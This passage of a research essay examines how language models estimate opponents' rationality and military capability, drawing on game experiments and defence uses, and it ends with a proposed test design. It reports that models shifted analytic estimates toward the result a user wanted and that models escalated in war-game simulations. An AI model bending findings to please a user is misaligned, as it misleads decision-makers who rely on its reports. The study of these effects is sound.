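Analysts also infer what an opponent wants from what it does. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of inference with 47 choices between sets of sweets. Someone who takes one black sweet when they could have had a red and a green one must like black a lot, whereas taking the black sweet when nothing else was offered reveals very little.

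GPT-4o ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. Its ranking correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from a formula that assumes people choose rationally, and at 0.97 with the ranking people produced in an earlier experiment. People do not choose very rationally, but they interpret other people's choices as if they were rational. An analyst who checks a model's interpretation of an opponent's choices may therefore find it convincing because the analyst also assumes that the opponent chooses rationally.

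Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices in the gambles, so their study cannot show whether models predict those choices worse than people would. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be less swayed by risk than they are themselves. Human forecasters may therefore make a milder version of the same mistake.

### The number-guessing game

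In another common test, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. One who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and the next step gives 15. A player who reasons k steps picks 50 × (2/3)^k. If everyone reasons this way indefinitely, they all pick 0. Most people reason one or two steps.

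*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025), a study that HSE University publicised, led to reports in late 2025 that chatbots overestimate how clever people are. The study repeated 16 versions of the game from earlier experiments, with each of five models taking the place of a human player. The prompt described the opponents, and each model gave 50 answers per version. In the best-known version, students had picked 36.7 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini.

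A player who understands the students perfectly should guess lower than they do, so these figures don't necessarily show that models expect too much of people. If the students average 36.7, the number to aim for is two thirds of that, or about 24.5, and GPT-4o mini's 22.2 was close to it.

The table compares the models with this target in the four 18-player versions for which Alekseenko and colleagues give people's averages. Each model's figure is the target minus its average guess. A positive figure means the model guessed too low, because it expected its opponents to reason more than they had.

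| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | +0.8 | −6.9 | −6.1 | +4.4 | +11.5 |
| Students of various subjects, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | +8.3 | +2.5 | +2.2 | +9.6 | +21.7 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | −1.0 | −6.6 | −4.2 | −3.8 | +3.6 |
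| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | −2.7 | −7.9 | −8.9 | +5.3 | +11.9 |

By this measure, the models overrated their human opponents in 11 of 20 cases and underrated them in nine. Only Llama overrated them every time. Both GPT models underrated them in three of the four versions, including the one against game theory specialists.

This scoring assumes that the models were trying to win. The prompt also stated that each model had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that read this as an instruction to play like a typical student should have matched the students' average, but in 18 of the 20 cases the models guessed lower than people had. The prompt allows either reading, so the study is weak evidence that models in general overrate people.

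The experiment is better evidence that a description of the opponents changes a model's estimate. Conference audiences guessed about 10 lower than economics students, so an accurate player would have lowered its own guess by about 7. Claude and GPT-4o lowered theirs by 5 to 6, but Gemini and Llama lowered theirs by more than 15. Gemini and Llama correctly predicted that the conference audiences would reason further than the students, but exaggerated the difference. A model could also adjust its estimate too much in response to a description such as "elite unit" or "militia".

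Small differences between guesses mean little, because guesses depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Rewording the prompt with synonyms raised GPT-4o mini's average guess in the best-known version from 22.2 to 33.5. Guesses also varied with model size in a separate test of older Llama models on the same version, where the smallest model averaged 53 and the largest about 18.

Other studies disagree about how far models reason. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that models took no more than about one step of reasoning, fewer than people took in earlier experiments. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that models trained to reason at length can outperform people.

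*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) used a two-player version of the guessing game. It converted average guesses into steps of reasoning, which gave 0.84 for students, 1.28 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.69 for GPT-4o. Professionals came out at 1.45, based on an average guess of 27.7. Alekseenko and colleagues report an average guess of 21.7 for what appears to be the same group, and that would be about two steps.

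The two-player game is a poor test of what a model expects from its opponent. With two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose. A player who sees this does not need to predict the opponent's choice. None of the models' 500 answers to the two-player versions in the study by Alekseenko and colleagues explained this, so models that seem to expect sophisticated opponents can miss a simple solution.

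### What people expect of language models

People can overrate models too. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player version of the game for money, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the models, and the share who picked 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the models, six said models could reason their way to it, and four expected the models to cooperate.

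Both models were early versions, and both had picked 50. The students had little experience with such opponents and overrated them, so unfamiliarity does not always lead people to underestimate. Their mistake did not make them lose, because any guess below 50 wins when both opponents pick 50. A student who picked 0 because they expected the models to play well would have won without learning how badly the models had played.

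Task order may explain some of the difference, because everyone played against people first and could have improved with practice. In the three sessions where students had played other versions before the relevant game against people, the difference in average guesses shrank to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Stated and internal beliefs

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred a model's expectations from its answers, but its internal calculations may contain a better estimate. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with three models whose internal numbers researchers can inspect. The models played a repeated game with two choices, a simplified form of poker, and a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word. The researchers asked the models about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card or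 habits. They also trained linear probes, simple formulas like those Deas and McKeown used, to predict the same facts from the models' internal numbers.

The probes were more accurate than the models' stated answers in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word test, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method.

The probes had an advantage because they learned from examples with the correct answers. To check whether the probes were making the inferences themselves rather than reading them from the models, Sobotka and colleagues trained similar formulas on the raw record of the game. These did almost as well at estimating an opponent's habits, which mostly requires counting past moves. But they did little better than chance at harder inferences, such as which of two types of opponent the model faced, so the models must have computed some of this internally. The models also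 had to state their beliefs in one line, without reasoning first, and might have given better answers if allowed to write more.

Better beliefs did not reliably lead to better play. In the repeated game, the best reply to the beliefs the probes detected would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games, partly because the models favoured the option labelled "A". Their internal beliefs also changed too little in response to new evidence as a game went on. An analyst who reads only a model's answer could therefore get a worse estimate than the model's internal beliefs would support.

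### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the gambling or number-guessing experiments on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, in which Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. They designed four games in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different move, and changed the familiar rules so that models could not rely on published solutions.

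In one game, two players each ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, and the best reply to 68 is 66.

When the prompt described how far the opponent would reason, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma chose the right move 71 to 93% of the time, depending on the game. Claude was right only 41 to 54% of the time. It usually reasoned one step too few against opponents who reasoned several steps ahead, so it slightly underestimated them.

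The models did worse in most games when they saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves. When those moves were least random, the models still chose correctly 80 to 91% of the time in the game with the bonus of 24, but less than 3% of the time in a bargaining game. Against an opponent that did not reason about others at all, they correctly predicted its next move but then replied as if it would think several steps ahead, so the predictions alone would have suggested that the models understood the opponent.

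Apart from that case, the models' moves mostly matched their stated beliefs when the records were clear. This differs from what Sobotka and colleagues found, perhaps because these models could reason before they moved. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, whose moves largely matched its stated beliefs in games with two options but less so with three. Both studies used computer players as opponents, so neither shows whether newer models still overestimate people.

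### Whether more rational means more capable

Liu and colleagues measured an error about how people choose, which is closer to intention than to capability. Expecting people to be more rational differs from expecting them to be more capable. For example, someone who takes a sure $5 over a gamble worth $6 on average dislikes risk, but that preference is little evidence of how well they could plan an attack.

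Reasoning through more steps in the guessing game is more like a skill, but extra steps do not always help. A player who guesses 0 against ordinary students will usually lose to one who guesses 24. The better player predicts the others' choices accurately, even if those choices are far from what a textbook recommends.

An assessor who expects textbook rationality could also underestimate an opponent who succeeds in an unorthodox way, as American engineers did with Japan's lightly built Zero fighter. A model might work out what a standard attack requires, find that the opponent lacks the trucks or aircraft for it, and conclude that no attack is possible. It could also overestimate an army that has the right equipment but uses it badly, as Russia's did in 2022. These experiments cannot test for either mistake, because the rules of every game list all the permitted moves, and no opponent can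 win by doing something the model has not considered.

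## How a model's prior beliefs could distort a threat assessment

A model's bias affects a threat assessment only if analysts use the model and let it influence their conclusions. Many people in defence already use AI models. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, about half a million of them almost daily. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure a day later. Much of this use is for office work, but the Pentagon also plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks.

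The CIA wants to use AI models more directly in analysis. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would flag trends, check drafts against the agency's standards and help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence report. He added that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). But helping to draft key judgments would probably involve some of that thinking. The agency had also produced its first AI-generated intelligence report, with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, promised to take "smart risks" with new technology and said that only people can decide which path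 to follow.

Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments" and target identification during strikes on Iran. An Anthropic official quoted in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) worried that the company had not validated the model for compiling target lists.

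### One report on its way to the analyst

Suppose an analyst asks a model whether a militia in a poor country could destroy aircraft at a nearby base with drones. The files contain several hundred documents on the militia. In one, a local source describes the militia's crews flying 20 drones together at a target the size of a hangar.

The model first has to find the report on the militia's drones. If it ranks documents by how well they fit the question and associates militias with rifles and pickup trucks, it may rank this report below dozens of routine ones, so that the analyst never sees it. The experiments on how models judge groups and countries did not involve searching files, so they give no direct evidence that this happens. Israel's army made a similar mistake without a model when it stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies.

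If the report gets through, the model summarises it. "Flew 20 drones together at a hangar-sized target" could become "is experimenting with drones", which is true but leaves out the number, the coordination and the target. The evidence for this kind of loss is indirect. Nicolas and Caliskan found that a model can avoid unfavourable words about a group and still seldom mention its competence, and Abboud and colleagues found that models often framed the same act differently when the countries were swapped. Summaries can also lose the source's voice. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write a paper on how models make people's thinking more alike, told Defense One that a model's rewriting "washes away signals about who the author is". An analyst who reads the original may notice that the source knows a lot about drones, but may miss this when reading only the summary.

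Next the model judges how reliable the source is. It has good reason to doubt a source that has exaggerated before or could not have seen the drill, but not one it doubts only because militias of this kind are supposed to be incapable of such a drill. That belief already lowers the prior, so using it again to discount the report counts it twice. The CIA's analysts may have done something like this in the 1940s, when their old figure for Soviet uranium ore led them to discount the evidence from Bitterfeld. The closest evidence for models is the experiment in which GPT-4o mini scored identical manuscripts lower when they named a less prestigious institution. That bias concerns a document's author, which is slightly different from bias about the actor it describes. Deas and McKeown's probes also scored informal writing as less competent, which could count against a villager's account of the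 drill.

The model may then list explanations. The drones could be for surveillance, the drill could be propaganda, or the source could be lying. If the list leaves out the possibility that the militia can hit parked aircraft, later reports cannot raise its probability, because nobody is tracking it. Dehghani suspects that models make such omissions more likely. He thinks they tend to give the most likely and "idealized" answers, and so discourage the intuitive thinking that experienced analysts use to spot rare exceptions. This is an opinion, and confirming it would take an experiment with analysts. The gambling studies are loosely consistent with it, since models in those studies predicted that people would make the textbook choice more often than people actually did.

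### The probability

The model, or the analyst using its summary, then has to estimate a probability from the report. Suppose a fair judge, before reading the report, would give a 20% chance that the militia can carry out the attack. Suppose also that such a report would appear 60% of the time if the militia were capable and 10% of the time if it were not, so the report is six times as likely if the militia is capable.

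In a hypothetical group of 100 militias that look like this one, 20 are capable, and 12 of those produce such a report. Eight of the 80 that are not capable also produce one. Of the 20 militias with a report, 12 are capable, so a report raises the probability that a militia is capable from 20% to 60%.

A model with a prior of 5% assumes that only five of the 100 militias are capable. On average, three of those five produce a report, and so do 9.5 of the other 95. Capable militias therefore account for three of the 12.5 reports, or 24%. The model treats the report the same way a fair judge would, but its lower prior makes its answer less than half the judge's.

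If the model also discounts the report, it might assume that incapable militias produce such reports 30% of the time instead of 10%. A capable militia is then only twice as likely as an incapable one to produce a report. Three capable militias and 28.5 incapable ones now produce a report, so the probability that the militia is capable is about 10%.

Suppose the base commander will pay for new defences once the probability reaches 30%. The table shows what happens as more reports arrive, assuming they are independent and equally strong.

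| Prior | How many times likelier each report is if the militia is capable | After one report | After two reports | Reports needed to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 60% | 90% | 1 |
| 20% | 2 | 33% | 50% | 1 |
| 5% | 6 | 24% | 65% | 2 |
| 5% | 2 | 10% | 17% | 4 |

After one report, the low prior does more harm than discounting the evidence. The low prior alone would stop the commander from acting, whereas discounting alone leaves the probability just above 30%. After two reports, discounting does more harm. Good evidence soon overcomes a low prior, but a model that discounts every report falls further behind a fair judge with each one. A model with both faults needs four reports where a fair judge needs one, and the militia may attack before the fourth arrives.

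The 30% threshold could come from comparing costs. Suppose the defences cost $30 million and would save $100 million of aircraft, and the militia will attack if it can. At 60%, going without defences means an average loss of $60 million, twice the cost of the defences. At 24%, the average loss seems to be only $24 million, so the commander doesn't buy the defences and is $30 million worse off on average.

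This conclusion depends on 20% being the right prior. If only five in a hundred similar militias can really do it, 24% is the correct answer and the commander is right to wait. The arithmetic shows how much a discount would matter, but not whether models have one or whether they update as the formula requires. In the repeated game that Sobotka and colleagues studied, models' internal beliefs changed too little as new evidence came in, which would keep the answer even closer to the prior.

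### Pressure from the question

The wording of an analyst's question may also change a model's answer. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, a working paper from February, tested whether more capable models resist this better. They invented five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, so they knew the merger's true effect. Prices rose by 7 to 10% in three departments and not at all in the other three, for an average increase of about 4% by the end. A competent but simpler analysis would find about 2%.

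Fourteen models that could write and run their own code received the data. One prompt asked each model to determine the effect. Another included the sentence "I want to show that hospitals raise prices", and a third stated that the user wanted to show that hospitals do not. The data and the question stayed the same. Most models answered each prompt 30 times.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often shifted their estimates most towards the result the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted to find no effect. Newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. The same pattern appeared when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several reasonable ways to analyse the data, and infer which result the user wants, has more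 opportunities to reach that result.

One could object that "I want to show" is an instruction, which a helpful assistant follows. The paper's answer is that a model can present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimate. This is convincing here, because people's preferences do not change the size of a price rise. However, the paper measures stability by the share of its neutral estimate that a model gives up under pressure, so a model that never found the effect would have nothing to give up and would get a perfect score. This could explain some of the trade-off. The study also covers statistics rather than intelligence reports, and its models are about a year old.

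A model could distort a threat assessment in this way even if its prior beliefs about the militia were fair. It might give a low estimate of the threat to an office that asks it to show that the base is safe, and a high one to an office that wants money for defences. The wishful thinking would start with the analyst, and the model would supply figures to support it. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question neutrally and with wording that favours each answer, and treating a shift in the answers as a warning.

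### What the analyst does with the answer

A biased estimate from the model may not change the decision. If the analyst reads the drone report, independently reaches 60% and averages that with the model's 24%, the result is 42%, well above the commander's 30% threshold. Averaging with the model's 10% would still give 35%. The combined estimate would fall below 30% only if the analyst gave the 24% estimate more than five sixths of the weight. The danger therefore depends heavily on how much people defer to a model and whether they have seen the evidence themselves.

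Defense One describes a January 2026 study in which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgment. People relied on the model's answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". An analyst who did this would adopt the model's low opinion of the militia. A Princeton paper from February found that talking to a popular chatbot in its default form made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that agreed with them. An analyst looking for agreement would become surer of the opinion they already held. Neither study seems to have been about intelligence analysts, who are trained to question sources, but Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring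 how AI tools affected their users.

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, deference to AI nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship on the basis of false intelligence. CNN revealed the case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to a retelling in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format this as a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying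 intelligence and called off the operation.

The account comes from four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. If the account is right, the familiar format hid how weak the analysis was. The error was a false alarm, so it is evidence that people pass on a model's mistakes, but not that models underrate anyone. A missed threat would be much harder to discover, because when a model wrongly dismisses a ship, no aircraft take off and nobody has a reason to look at the intelligence again. Reported incidents will therefore tend to make models look alarmist, whichever error is more common.

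### Models in simulated crises

Officials may also ask a model what to do about a threat, and researchers have tested models' advice more than their estimates of capability. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five models play war games in which a single model controlled eight countries for 14 days. Each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiations to nuclear attack. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. In the other, Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios and found that their responses differed widely. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

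Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about such results is premature. They reran part of the first experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, and scored its actions from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear ones. The average score was 6.37 per country. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, from 1 to almost zero reduced the score by 48%. Telling the model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before acting reduced it by 57%, and the nuclear attacks stopped. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%.

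These are large effects for such simple changes, though they come from one small model and ten games per setting. The scores do not show how the model assessed its opponents. A country might attack because it overrates the threat or because it underrates the other side's ability to retaliate, and the scores would look the same in both cases. The remedies also might not correct a tendency to underrate unfamiliar actors. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, so a model that usually underrates a militia would do so more consistently. If one extra instruction can more than halve a model's aggression, the model's advice depends heavily on who writes its instructions.

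### When many analysts use one model

Suppose five analysts at different agencies all conclude that the militia is harmless. If each is right 70% of the time and they work independently, their agreement raises the odds that the militia is harmless from even to about 69 to 1. If all five took the answer from the same model, and the model is right 70% of the time, the odds rise only to 7 to 3. Someone reading the five reports may not know that they share a source. Specialists who shared a false belief about Japan could mislead an analyst in the same way.

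Human analysts can disagree widely. Allen and Peterson cite a 2018 study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data and reported effects ranging from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no effect. Neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained the spread. Such disagreement at least shows readers that the data leave room for doubt. If most of the teams had relied on one model, they might have agreed closely, and the doubt would have been harder to see.

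Using several models should give some protection against a shared error, but perhaps not much. The Chinese and American models that Di and colleagues tested rated largely the same regions' people as competent. If models from rival companies in rival countries rate the people of Qinghai similarly, they may well rate a militia similarly too. Ellis said the CIA wants to use several suppliers, but his stated reason was to avoid depending on one company's rules. CNN reports that military and intelligence organisations already use different systems, with no common standard for checking their output. Without such a standard, any error is harder to catch.

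### Old information and little information

A model's training data ends at some date, but people go on using the model for months or years afterwards, which makes an improving actor look weaker than it is. If a militia doubles its stock of drones every year and the model's information is two years old, the model will put the stock at a quarter of its true size, even if it has no bias against the militia. The training data of a model trained in 2016 would have covered Ukraine's army largely through its defeats in 2014 and early 2015, and would have contained nothing about the artillery it had built up by 2019. Old information also makes a declining actor look stronger than it is, such as an army that has since lost its best units.

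Giving the model recent documents helps, but they have to outweigh what it learned in training. As in the table above, an outdated prior of 5% does limited damage if the model gives new reports their full weight, and much more if it discounts them because they conflict with that prior.

Actors that rarely appear in the training data cause a different problem. A model that has almost no data on a particular militia has to rely on data about militias in general. This can be reasonable. If five in a hundred militias can destroy aircraft with drones, a model that gives each militia a 5% chance of having that ability is calibrated. But it will give the five capable militias the same low figure as the rest, and those five are the ones that appear in histories of intelligence failure. The model applies a capability discount only if it keeps to the general figure after it is given good evidence about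 the particular militia, or if the general figure is too low.

Experiments suggest that a model's prior beliefs could distort a threat assessment, but the direction of the error varies. Models rated students from Qinghai and Ningxia, which have small populations, as less likely to do well than otherwise identical students from Henan. Claude Opus 5 could supply so few accurate statistics about Africa that its estimates of strength there would often rest on guesses. Yet older models made some poor regions look better off than they are. A stereotype could also lead a model to overrate a little-known actor, as students overrated chatbots they had hardly used.

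### Where a model could do better than an analyst

A model might remove the causes of some historical errors. Before 1941 few Western officers could read Japanese, and British instructors' reports on Ukrainian troops never reached the people judging Ukraine's readiness. A model that can search a whole archive in many languages could have found those reports. Elbaum and Panter expect models to take in far more material than people can, and faster. But knowing a country takes more than reading its language, which was Roni Numa's objection to replacing Arabic experts with software. Kazenwadel and Steinert's results also suggest asking a model the same question in more than one language, since GPT-3.5's estimates of deaths changed with the language of the question.

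The Israeli officers who dismissed V.'s warning about Jericho Wall would have had to contradict their superiors to accept it. Allen and Peterson mention that models may have an advantage here because they have no careers or favourite theories to protect, but their own results weaken this argument. The models they tested still moved towards the answer the user wanted. An analyst who knows what the general hopes to hear may word the question in a way that suggests that answer, and the model may then favour it.

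Models could make analysis easier to check. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that well-designed AI tools could record each step, including the rejected hypotheses and doubts about sources that finished reports usually leave out. A reviewer could then see that the drone report had been ranked too low to reach the analyst, or that nobody had listed an attack on parked aircraft as a possibility.

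Elbaum and Panter write that models can generate ideas without human bias or emotion. The claim about bias is too strong, because models learn from what people have written and reproduce many of their opinions. A biased model could still be useful if its errors offset the analyst's. If the right answer is 60% and the analyst estimates 30% while the model estimates 70%, their average of 50% is much better than the analyst's estimate. If the model estimates 24%, the average of 27% is worse than the analyst's estimate. Which case is more likely depends on how far, and in which direction, analysts and models err about the same actors, and the studies of analysts and of models have not measured both together.

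## How to test for a capability discount

An actor-swap test can show whether a model gives lower estimates because of who the actor is, and scoring its forecasts against what actors later did can show whether those estimates were too low. The design proposed below combines the two. Researchers already use both methods for other purposes, but nobody appears to have combined them to study judgments of capability.

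### Swapping the actor

The researcher first writes a set of dossiers. Each describes a force's people, equipment, training, supplies and past performance, and ends with a question about one task. For the militia with drones, the question could be how likely the force is to destroy aircraft parked at a base 30 kilometres away within a month, if its leaders order the attack. Including the order as a condition keeps the question about capability rather than intention. Setting the distance and deadline keeps the model from answering about a harder task for some actors than for others.

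The model receives each dossier in four versions, which differ only in whether the facts are attributed to a familiar actor, an unfamiliar actor, a fictional actor or an unnamed force. The dossier should contain every fact that matters for the task, so that the name adds as little information as possible. It also has to be believable for all the actors. When Salnikov and colleagues swapped country names, the models often rejected both views. Drone crews are a better subject than aircraft carriers because a dossier about them could describe many forces.

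The version without a name shows how the model rates the force on the facts alone. If the model rates the unfamiliar actor and the fictional one equally far below the nameless force, the likely cause is unfamiliarity. If it rates the unfamiliar actor lower but the fictional one as highly as the nameless force, the low rating probably reflects the model's associations with the real actor. The model may instead rate only the familiar actor above the nameless force, because it overrates well-known forces. If the test compared only the familiar and unfamiliar actors, this would look like a discount.

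Each type of actor needs several names, which the researcher assigns to dossiers at random. Otherwise the researcher could mistake a belief about one militia for a belief about unfamiliar actors in general.

### The arithmetic of the gap

A simple statistical model describes the answers for the familiar and unfamiliar actors:

logit(p) = d + b × u

Here p is the probability the model gives, d is the dossier effect, or how capable the force looks on the facts, and u is 1 for an unfamiliar actor and 0 for a familiar one. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The researcher estimates b from the answers, and a negative b means the model rates unfamiliar actors lower on the same facts.

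If b is −0.5 and the model gives the familiar actor a 50% chance, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. Subtracting 0.5 and converting back to a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%, for the unfamiliar actor. The same b would lower 90% to about 85%, and 10% to about 6%. Logarithms of odds suit the problem because subtracting a fixed number of percentage points would push some low estimates below zero.

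The researcher can also tell a low prior from a habit of discounting reports by writing dossiers with no drone reports, one report and two reports, and checking whether the gap between the biased and correct estimates grows. In the militia example, the biased model started from 5% instead of 20%, a difference of −1.56 in log odds. If a low prior is the only problem, that gap stays the same however many reports arrive. A model that treats each report as twice as likely if the militia is capable, when it is really six times as likely, falls a further 1.10 behind with each report.

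*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites an earlier study, EvolveCast, in which models usually revised their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently when new evidence arrived. Such caution would count as a capability discount only if it were greater for unfamiliar actors than for familiar ones.

The number of dossiers needed depends on how much the gap varies from one dossier to the next. Suppose the differences between the paired answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The test then needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 5)², or about 71 dossiers. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points would take four times as many.

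A test needs multiple dossiers. Asking about one drone unit a hundred times averages out the model's random variation, but the answers are still evidence about only that drone unit. Abboud and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by treating the scenario, rather than the single answer, as the unit of analysis when they calculated their margins of error.

### Why a gap may be justified

A gap in the swap test shows that the name affects the model's judgment, but that effect may be justified. No dossier is complete, and the name lets the model use everything else it knows about the actor's past. In early 2022, a dossier on the Russian army that listed its aircraft, tanks and reforms would have looked impressive. A judge who learned that the force was Russia's and marked it down for low morale and a lack of sergeants would have made a better forecast.

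Suppose 70% of the familiar forces that fit a dossier can carry out the task but only 60% of the unfamiliar ones can, perhaps because observers overlook more of the unfamiliar forces' weaknesses. The right value of b is then about −0.44. A researcher who expected zero would wrongly conclude that an accurate model was biased. A model with no gap would treat the actors equally but overrate the unfamiliar ones, underrate the familiar ones, or both. Choi and colleagues described this conflict between equal treatment and accuracy.

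A lower rating for the militia is harder to explain by missing information when the dossier describes its crews, drills and last three attacks than when it only lists equipment. But the researcher cannot prove that the dossier includes every relevant fact, so a baseline has to come from how forces actually perform.

### Scoring forecasts by actor

In the second half of the design, the model forecasts events whose outcomes will become known, and the researcher compares the model's signed error for familiar and unfamiliar actors. Suitable questions include whether a country's next satellite launch will reach orbit, how far a new missile will fly in its first test, and whether a rebel group besieging a town will capture it within 60 days. In each case the actor has already decided to try, so the result depends less on its intentions.

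For yes-or-no questions, the average signed error is the average forecast minus the share of attempts that succeeded. If the model gives unfamiliar actors an average chance of 30% and they succeed 42% of the time, the error is −12 points. If it gives familiar actors 50% and they succeed 52% of the time, the error is −2 points. The model underrates both groups, but the unfamiliar actors by 10 points more. For quantities, dividing the error by the true value makes errors about large and small forces comparable. For example, MacArthur's headquarters estimated 70,000 Chinese troops when there were 300,000, an error of about −77%.

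Every question must be worded so that "yes" means the actor succeeded. If a forecaster gives a militia a 20% chance of taking a town and the town falls, the error is −80 points. If the question is instead whether the militia will fail, the same forecast becomes 80% and the error becomes +80. Averaging errors across both wordings would cancel them out and hide the discount.

Testing with forecasts takes far more cases than testing with dossiers, because chance affects each outcome. If the errors on single questions have a standard deviation of 45 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,270 questions on each type of actor. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 320. A model can answer that many questions in an afternoon, but the outcomes may not be known for years, and several questions about the same war would provide less evidence than the same number about unrelated events.

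The two results are most useful together. If the model rates unfamiliar actors lower in the swap test and its forecasts about them are also too low, a capability discount is the best explanation. If the swap test shows a gap but the forecasts are equally accurate for both types of actor, the name probably provided real information. If the forecasts are too low but the swap test shows no gap, this suggests that the model fails to find or recall the facts, since its ratings are fair when it is given all of them.

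### What could spoil the results

The most serious problem is that a model's training data may include the outcome. A model trained on accounts of the battle for Kyiv will not forecast that the city falls in three days, even if it underestimates armies like Ukraine's. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction can fix this. They gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the events had happened before every model's training data ended, and others after. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions overall, but only 33% on those about politics and geopolitics.

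Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length made no reference to later events in their reasoning in 98.8% of cases, yet they kept a larger advantage on the older questions than the other models did. Li and colleagues also checked whether the newer questions were harder. DeepSeek scored better than GPT-5.1 on questions from late 2024, which only DeepSeek's training data covered, but the two did about equally well on later events. The remedy is to use only events from after the training data ends, and to record the forecasts before the events happen. This rules out famous historical intelligence failures as test questions.

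The model may also recognise an actor whose name the researcher has removed. Anyone who has read the news since 2023 would recognise Hamas in a dossier about six battalions that plan to break through a border fence on a religious holiday. Changing the dates and places makes this less likely, as does combining facts from several forces in one dossier. Afterwards, in a new session, the researcher can ask the model to guess whom each dossier describes, then analyse the dossiers it identified correctly as a separate group. Checking whether the model mentioned the name in its reasoning isn't enough, given what Li and colleagues found about clean reasoning.

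Uneven refusals can distort the average. If a model refuses to answer about one actor in 10% of dossiers and averages 50% in the rest, its average over all dossiers could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, a range twice as wide as a 5-point gap. Some of the models that Abboud and colleagues tested rejected a premise for only one of the two countries, though telling them to accept it helped. The researcher should still count the rejections for each actor instead of discarding them, because a model that calls a militia's drill impossible may be showing the capability discount under study.

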